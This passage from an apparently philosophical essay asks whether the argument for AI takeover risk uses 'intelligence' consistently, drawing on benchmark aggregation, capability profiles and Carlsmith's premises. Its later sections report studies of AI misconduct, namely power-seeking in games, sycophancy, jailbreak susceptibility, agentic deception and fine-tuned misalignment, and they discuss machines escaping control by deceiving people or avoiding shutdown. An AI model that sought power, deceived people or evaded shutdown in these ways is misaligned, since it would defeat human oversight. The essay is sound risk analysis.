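| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Majority voting produces a cycle: A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. Counting each model's wins over all its rivals avoids the cycle and gives A and B ten wins each and C seven. Adding D breaks the tie, with B leading A by 19 wins to 16, even though D is worse than B on all nine tasks and the order of A and B hasn't changed on any of them.

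The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that trouble of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose we want a rule that combines several voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent ranking. The rule should work for any set of votes, and it should put X above Y if every voter does. The order of X and Y should depend only on how the voters order those two, and no single voter should always decide the outcome. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all these conditions when the number of voters is finite. Dominance escapes the theorem only because it doesn't rank every pair. Averaging the scores also escapes it, because it uses their sizes as well as their order, but then someone has to decide how many points in one ability are worth a point in another.

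Zhang and Hardt looked for this problem in 11 real benchmarks that rank models by their wins. In each, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would most change the order of that top group. In more than half of the benchmarks, these worst-case additions could move a top model by at least half the length of the group's ranking. Zhang and Hardt also found that the more the rankings of models differed between tasks, the less stable the overall ranking was. This is a problem for the risk argument, which depends on a broad set of abilities.

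Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, are more optimistic, because Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable set of votes and real ones have some structure. They treated measures of accuracy, speed and length of output as voters ranking language models on 57 academic subjects. On formal logic, the majority ranking was circular, since GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures. Across all their combinations of models, measures and subjects, however, majority voting gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random votes.

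Whether voting gave a consistent ranking depended on which measures it combined. Three measures of accuracy always gave one, but one measure of accuracy with two of efficiency did so only 81% of the time. In another collection of tests, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking. Voting works best when the measures nearly agree and there is little disagreement to resolve.

Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* gets around Arrow's theorem by using infinitely many voters. The voters are environments, and each votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are winning blocs. For any set, either the set or everything outside it wins, and the overlap of two winning blocs also wins. This produces a consistent ranking of all agents, and with the right kind of ultrafilter no single environment decides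 it. How much more reward an agent earns makes no difference. Alexander defends this by noting that all the rewards in an environment can be multiplied by 10,000 without changing it in any other way.

However, the ranking is useless for forecasting. Mathematicians can prove that such ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down. The definition also implies that no finite set of environments can be a winning bloc, so the finitely many tests people run could never affect which agent ranks higher. The ranking has one meaning throughout the risk argument, but it fails the requirement that a measure apply to actual systems.

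Another option is to accept a simpler, imperfect measure. Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, grants that agents probably can't be fully ranked by intelligence, but points out that psychologists study IQ anyway. The paper's measure ranks idealised agents by what they know about certain infinite numbers. An agent that knows another's code, and knows that the other is truthful, always ranks above it. The measure gives a full ranking, but the ranking doesn't have to follow useful abilities. A machine that knew this much about its successor would outrank it, even if the successor were better at everything useful.

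### Profiles of AI compared with people

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted tests of ten human abilities, gave each ability up to 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
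| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it is better on seven of the ten abilities and equal on the other three. It also dominates GPT-4 on the narrower abilities that make up those ten. Dominance is rare between random systems, but it occurred between these two generations of one company's models.

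Comparing the models with people is harder because each score stops at 10. An adult with full marks would dominate GPT-5 on this scale, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that current AI is far smarter than people on some specific tasks. Neither would dominate the other if the scores had no limit. Because of the limit, the scale can show machines catching up with people but not going well past them.

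The total score can also mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system that can't store new memories could still score 90, even though it would forget everything between sessions, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, uses the same example to object to equal weights, and doubts that a system with no lasting memory is generally intelligent. Dominance handles this case well because a machine that scores zero for memory can't dominate a person whose memory works, whatever it scores elsewhere.

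GPT-5's clearest weaknesses were storing memories, stating falsehoods as facts, reasoning about images, and working quickly with images and sound. It also got half marks for working out hidden rules and none for adapting to feedback. Newer models have closed at least one of those two gaps. By late 2026, the best models solved nearly all the ARC puzzles, which test working out hidden rules, and beat most people at the ARC games, which also require adapting to feedback. METR found in November 2026 that current systems still trail people in work that calls for judgement.

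Whether AI still lacks long-term memory depends partly on what counts as the system. A model can keep notes, search files or reread a very long conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. This suits the danger premise better, because people would have to control the whole system. However, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the workarounds to fail on long tasks, where the relevant history covers days or weeks.

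Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a profile that compares an AI with people on ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The AI and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same private tests under the same conditions. The AI's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

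A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the people in the sample on each faculty, but it may be a different half each time. Burnell and colleagues say such a system can match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together. A system just above the median on everything dominates only the people who are below the median on everything. That would be about 1 person in 1,024 if the faculties were independent, and 1 in 11 if scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of faculties. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten dominates at least 90% of people, because at most 1% beat it on each faculty and so at most 10% beat it on any.

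Burnell and colleagues published profiles of hypothetical systems because many of the tests needed to profile real ones didn't exist. They found large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to help fill them. The gap in social cognition is a particular problem for the risk argument, since a machine might escape control by persuading or deceiving people. Burnell and colleagues also want to measure a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, separately from its faculties, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

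### Danger without dominance

An AI can be dangerous long before it outperforms any person across all abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of dangerous AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a virus that causes a pandemic, one that can run complex attacks on power grids and financial systems, and one that can acquire resources and defend its own existence. None of these needs the ability to tell jokes or recognise tunes. A group of specialised systems might together outperform people at everything, even if no single system did.

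Requiring dominance by a wide margin makes the danger premise plausible, but a machine could be dangerous without it. The argument is valid and uses one sense of "intelligence", but it covers only machines that have overtaken people on every ability, including the one that improves most slowly. It excludes a machine with superhuman hacking skill and a poor memory, so anyone relying on it to warn of danger would be warned late.

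A defender can fix this by shortening the list to the abilities that matter for control. "More intelligent" then has a single sense in every premise, which is dominance on those abilities. The growth premise also becomes easier to support, because machines need to overtake people on fewer abilities. But the evidence for growth has to cover the same abilities. Most of it comes from mathematics and programming, while a struggle for control might depend on social skills. If the growth premise is true of the abilities that people measure and the danger premise is true of different ones, the argument equivocates again, even though both premises use the word "dominates".

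The human side of the comparison can also change between premises. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one well-educated adult and explicitly not with the combined skills of all such adults. The danger premise concerns everyone who might resist the machine, and dominating one adult doesn't imply dominating all those people together. A defender of the argument therefore has to keep both the list of abilities and the human opponent the same in every premise.

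## Can one measure support both growth and danger?

Even if a defender of the risk argument uses the same measure, list of abilities and human opponent throughout, the growth and danger premises may concern different levels of intelligence. Evidence about progress shows what level machines are likely to reach. That level could be well below the one at which, according to evidence about control, people would lose control of the machines.

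### The gap between thresholds

Let $M(s)$ be the score of a system $s$ on any one of the measures. The two premises then have this form:

- Growth: some system will have $M(s) > a$.
- Danger: any system with $M(s) > b$ would escape human control.

The conclusion that some system will escape human control follows only if $a$ is at least as high as $b$. If $a$ is lower, both premises can be true without any system escaping. Suppose some truck on a road is over 3 metres tall, and any truck over 4 metres tall will hit the bridge. "Tall" means the same thing both times, but it doesn't follow that a truck will hit the bridge.

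The gap is easy to miss because people often use one phrase, such as "far beyond the human level", for both thresholds. Müller and Cannon objected that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, but "far" can too. The phrase might mean "better than the best programmers" in a forecast and "able to defeat everyone who resists" in a warning.

Suppose, for example, that the evidence supports growth to a time horizon of one month, but a machine could escape human control only with a horizon of ten years. The second figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The gap is 120-fold, or about 6.9 doublings. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's recent trend suggests, machines would close it in about two years. At the slower rate in METR's original study, they would take about four. A defender therefore has to argue that the trend will continue well beyond the longest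 tasks anyone has tested.

Raising $b$ makes the danger premise more plausible and the growth premise less so, since a higher level is more dangerous but machines are less likely to reach it. A defender doesn't need to know $b$ exactly, though, because the conclusion is only that there is a risk. The table uses invented probabilities for three levels of ability.

| Highest level AI reaches | Chance of this | Chance that control fails at this level | Contribution to the risk |
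|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | | 29.5% |

No level makes both premises more likely than not. AI has an even chance of reaching level 2 or beyond, but control would probably hold at level 2. Control would probably fail at level 3, but AI probably won't get there. The total risk is still almost 30%. So if the evidence best supports growth to one level and danger at a higher one, the argument is weaker but not worthless.

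### How much growth, and of what

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth claim, that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 because companies spent much more on semiconductor research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Another is that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster.

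Thorstad also asks what has been growing. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Anyone who believes this would have to define intelligence in a way that makes it true, and then explain why so much of that intelligence brings so much power. Hardware has grown exponentially without making computers dangerous. On measures closer to what people mean by ability, such as skill at Go or at predicting the weather, that growth has produced at best linear gains.

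Thorstad invited advocates to find a performance metric that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had provided a plausible one. Time horizons are now a good candidate, but they meet only half of the challenge. Nobody has shown that doubling a machine's time horizon doubles its ability to gain power, or raises it by any other known amount.

The case for growth may also contain an equivocation. Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As an example, he suggested that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person meant the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at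 designing computers. A defender could use design ability as the measure in every premise, but would then have to show that a brilliant designer of AI is also hard to control.

In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author answer critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one that is easier to defend. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The form of this argument seems right, since machines only have to pass the threshold for danger, which need not be orders of magnitude above human level. But if growth is modest, the argument depends more on showing that the threshold is low.

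### Why ability alone does not fix the threshold

Whether people can control a machine depends on the people as well as the machine. The same model might be harmless on a disconnected computer and dangerous with a power company's passwords. The danger also depends on how many copies are running and whether they try to escape. The threshold $b$ on any scale of ability therefore varies with the machine's resources, its access, the defences against it and how it tends to behave.

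Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because of knowledge, tools and cooperation that other people built up over time. A machine as intelligent as one person would need access to these to have even Bob's power.

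A machine somewhat smarter than any person would also be much weaker than a society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace points out that it took this long even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. Grace concludes that the total amount of machine thinking matters. Machines that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but machines as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. A score for one copy of a model doesn't show which of these cases we are in.

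Counting the copies may not be enough either. In the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, the co-author compared adding copies of an AI researcher to cloning one talented engineer. The clones could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must hire weaker and weaker candidates. A commenter answered that a company staffed entirely by clones would produce groupthink, because they would all have the same blind spots. Both points seem plausible, and testing one copy can't show which matters more.

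Grace adds that intelligence competes with other advantages, including money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far from world domination. These comparisons are suggestive, but the differences between people are small compared with the lead AI would have in the risk argument, and gnats survive partly because elephants have no use for their resources. Grace anticipates the objection about differences between people and points out that the range of human skill is large in chess, for example. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

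In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI on the difference between capability and power. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect people and organisations to remain in control of it. They consider "superintelligence", as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their essay, they see power rather than intelligence as the crucial variable for risk.

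In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that many limits on an AI's power are external to it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They say AI must reach certain capability thresholds to have large effects, but reaching them isn't always enough. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard to achieve. They count our tools as part of human ability, so better AI can also increase the abilities of the people who have to control it.

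This last point means that $b$ can move. Suppose the threshold for danger is 20 points above today's best model on the Epoch index, and scores keep rising by 14 points a year. If defences stayed the same, machines would pass the threshold in about 17 months. If better defences raised the threshold by 10 points a year, machines would take five years to pass it, and if they raised it by 14 points a year, machines would never pass it.

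But external limits vary in strength. A cleverer machine can't make concrete set much faster, but it might steal a password or persuade an official to waive a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, some external limits are much weaker than they look. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, also objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

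### Whether ability brings power

One reply is that ability tends to bring resources. A very capable machine could earn money, find security flaws or persuade people to help it. Grace accepts part of this reply and guesses that AI would be better than people at extracting what humanity already knows and at coordinating. But a machine with these abilities might not be allowed to profit from them, since its owners could sell its work and keep the proceeds.

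Another reply is that strategic ability is part of general ability, since gaining allies, hiding intentions and acquiring money are all tasks. This reply is good for measures that include them, such as dominance on a complete list of tasks, but much weaker for an index of mathematics and programming tests.

Including power in the measure also creates a problem, as Hanson's question about wealth suggested. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. A critic asked whether the most powerful politicians were then the most intelligent people in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that by this definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that political power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate.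 He adds that training AI to code well is not strongly correlated with gaining either. He expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one machine to outthink everyone.

A reader answered that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could cooperate in ways that people can't. Human groups have to find leaders whom others will follow, but copies with a shared goal might not need leaders. This is a serious possibility, but it depends on how well the copies work together and how much computing power they have, neither of which is part of a single copy's score.

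A compromise would be to measure how much power an agent could gain from a standard starting position, such as a fixed sum of money and an ordinary internet connection, much as poker players start a tournament with equal chips. This measure would count strategic ability as intelligence, but not inherited wealth. It wouldn't determine the threshold, though, because real agents start with unequal resources, and a weaker agent with enough resources can beat a stronger one. When agents are otherwise equal, the threshold might also be very close, since Hutter suggests that a tiny lead could be decisive.

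Even if AI systems gain power, people may not lose control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts money and widely useful technologies as forms of power. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power, and asks separately whether this would disempower humanity. People and AI systems can both become more powerful at once, as when a new technology benefits everyone, so a rise in AI systems' power doesn't by itself show that people have lost control.

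### What general scores track

How closely general ability is related to dangerous ability and bad conduct is partly an empirical question. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models of the time. They scored each model's general capability using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks, which accounted for about 71% of the variance. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on various safety tests. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models had more of the property.

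| Property | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 0.88 |
| Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| Hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.67 |
| Power-seeking and harmful conduct in text-based games | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| Giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training | 0.28 to 0.43 |

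Scores on hazardous knowledge correlated with the general capability component about as strongly as the 12 ordinary benchmarks did. If the component accounts for 71% of the variance in those benchmarks, its typical correlation with each is about the square root of 0.71, or 0.84. This supports the idea that models gain some dangerous abilities as their general scores rise, even if nobody trains for them. But making a weapon takes more than knowing how, and a correlation across models doesn't identify a score at which people would lose control of a model.

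The more capable models knew more about ethics but behaved somewhat worse in the games, though Ren and colleagues describe the correlation between capability and conduct in the games as low and note that scores on that test differed little between models. The result fits Dung's distinction between moral reasoning and the motive to act on it. Ren and colleagues also warn against relying on a neat division between knowledge and conduct without measuring each.

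These models are very old, and developers have since changed how they train for safety. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) covers ten model variants that acted as agents and chose among six tools. Their misconduct rates ranged from 22% to 98%, and eight of the ten exceeded 65%. Models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, used much less strategic deception than their standard versions, but their rate of open misconduct was higher, at around 80%. So whether greater ability makes conduct better or worse can depend on which kind of misconduct is measured.

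The direction of the trend has limited bearing on the orthogonality thesis, which says only that an agent can be intelligent without having good goals, not that intelligence and good goals are uncorrelated. If every new model behaved better than the last, this might only show that developers had become better at training them. The thesis would be in doubt if nobody could build a capable model that behaved badly.

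Experiments that change conduct directly are therefore more informative. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares 15 models, including base models, versions made harmful by further training on particular material, and versions later retrained to behave well. The base models were almost harmless, and the harmful behaviour came from the added training. Across the models, harmful intentions and actual harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90. If a model keeps most of its abilities through such training, models with similar abilities can behave very differently. This supports the orthogonality thesis for current models, although conduct in a test is not the same as a final goal. The study also doesn't show that a far more capable system would be as easy to change.

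For the danger premise, the same result means that two models with equal scores can pose very different risks. A measure that leaves out conduct therefore fits the orthogonality thesis, but it can't be used alone to identify which systems would try to escape.

### Doing without the word "intelligence"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids a single measure altogether. Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about systems with three properties:

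- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that, done well enough, give significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or political strategy.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power would allow them to do.

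The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
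4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with very damaging results (65%).
5. Some of this will go far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The estimates are personal judgements, but the argument's structure deals with the gap between thresholds. Carlsmith treats the step from outperforming people at important tasks to defeating humanity as a separate premise, the fifth, and gives it a probability well below 1. Resources, access and defences all affect that probability, so a score for ability doesn't have to include them. The third premise also replaces the orthogonality thesis with a claim about which systems are hard to build.

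Equivocation is still possible, but it could now occur in any of several terms. "Some set of tasks" could mean programming when someone presents evidence for growth and political strategy when someone argues for danger. The word "planning" may cause more trouble. Grace makes a similar point about "goal-directedness". An agent that always does whatever best serves one fixed goal has reason to want control of almost everything, but buyers may mostly want systems that pursue goals in a more limited way. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple if-then rules, without looking for new ways to make it tidier. If economic pressure leads companies to build this kind of system and the danger comes from the other kind, then calling both "goal-directed" in the same argument is equivocation.

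Dividing the problem in this way is still an improvement. The separate terms are narrower than "intelligence", and researchers can test some of them individually, for example by checking whether a model makes long plans or understands how it could avoid being switched off. If one premise looks weak, the others keep their meaning, and the estimate changes by a known amount. But a rising trend in one overall score then supports only part of the argument.

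### The candidates compared

The table assumes that each candidate's defender has already fixed every choice its definition leaves open, such as a reference machine or a list of tasks. Without those choices, no candidate has a single definition throughout. The measures with the best evidence of growth tend to have the weakest connection with danger. The exceptions are broad optimization power and dominance, which are more closely connected with danger because they cover many more abilities than anyone has tested.

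| Candidate | One definition | Applies to actual systems | Growth plausible | Danger plausible | Orthogonality plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Υ) | Yes | Barely: approximate scores for simple agents only | Unclear, because nobody knows where people score | Weakly: it ignores speed and the possibility of editing the machine | No for a machine's own goals, but perhaps for designs that can take different goals |
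| Cross-domain optimization power | Yes, if "efficient" is dropped everywhere | No scores for people or general AI systems | Plausible, but without evidence in bits | Yes, if the machine outdoes everyone who might resist | Yes |
| Capability measured against task difficulty | Yes | Yes | Yes near the human level, but hard to measure far above it | Weakly on current tests, which are mostly written questions | Yes, if the system tries |
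| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes | Only through substitutes such as puzzles and games | Partly: machines learn some new games faster than most people | Only with enough training to turn efficiency into skill | Yes |
| Capability index | Yes | Yes for AI, but not for people | Strong evidence of rising scores, but no human level to pass | Weakly: no known score at which control fails | Yes, if the system tries |
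| Time horizon | Yes | Yes, mainly for software tasks | Yes, with the clearest trend | Uncertain: long software tasks may not test what escape requires | Yes, if the system tries |
| Dominance across a capability profile | Yes | Partly: many abilities lack good tests | Plausible, but delayed by the slowest ability | Yes, with a wide margin on a complete list | Yes |
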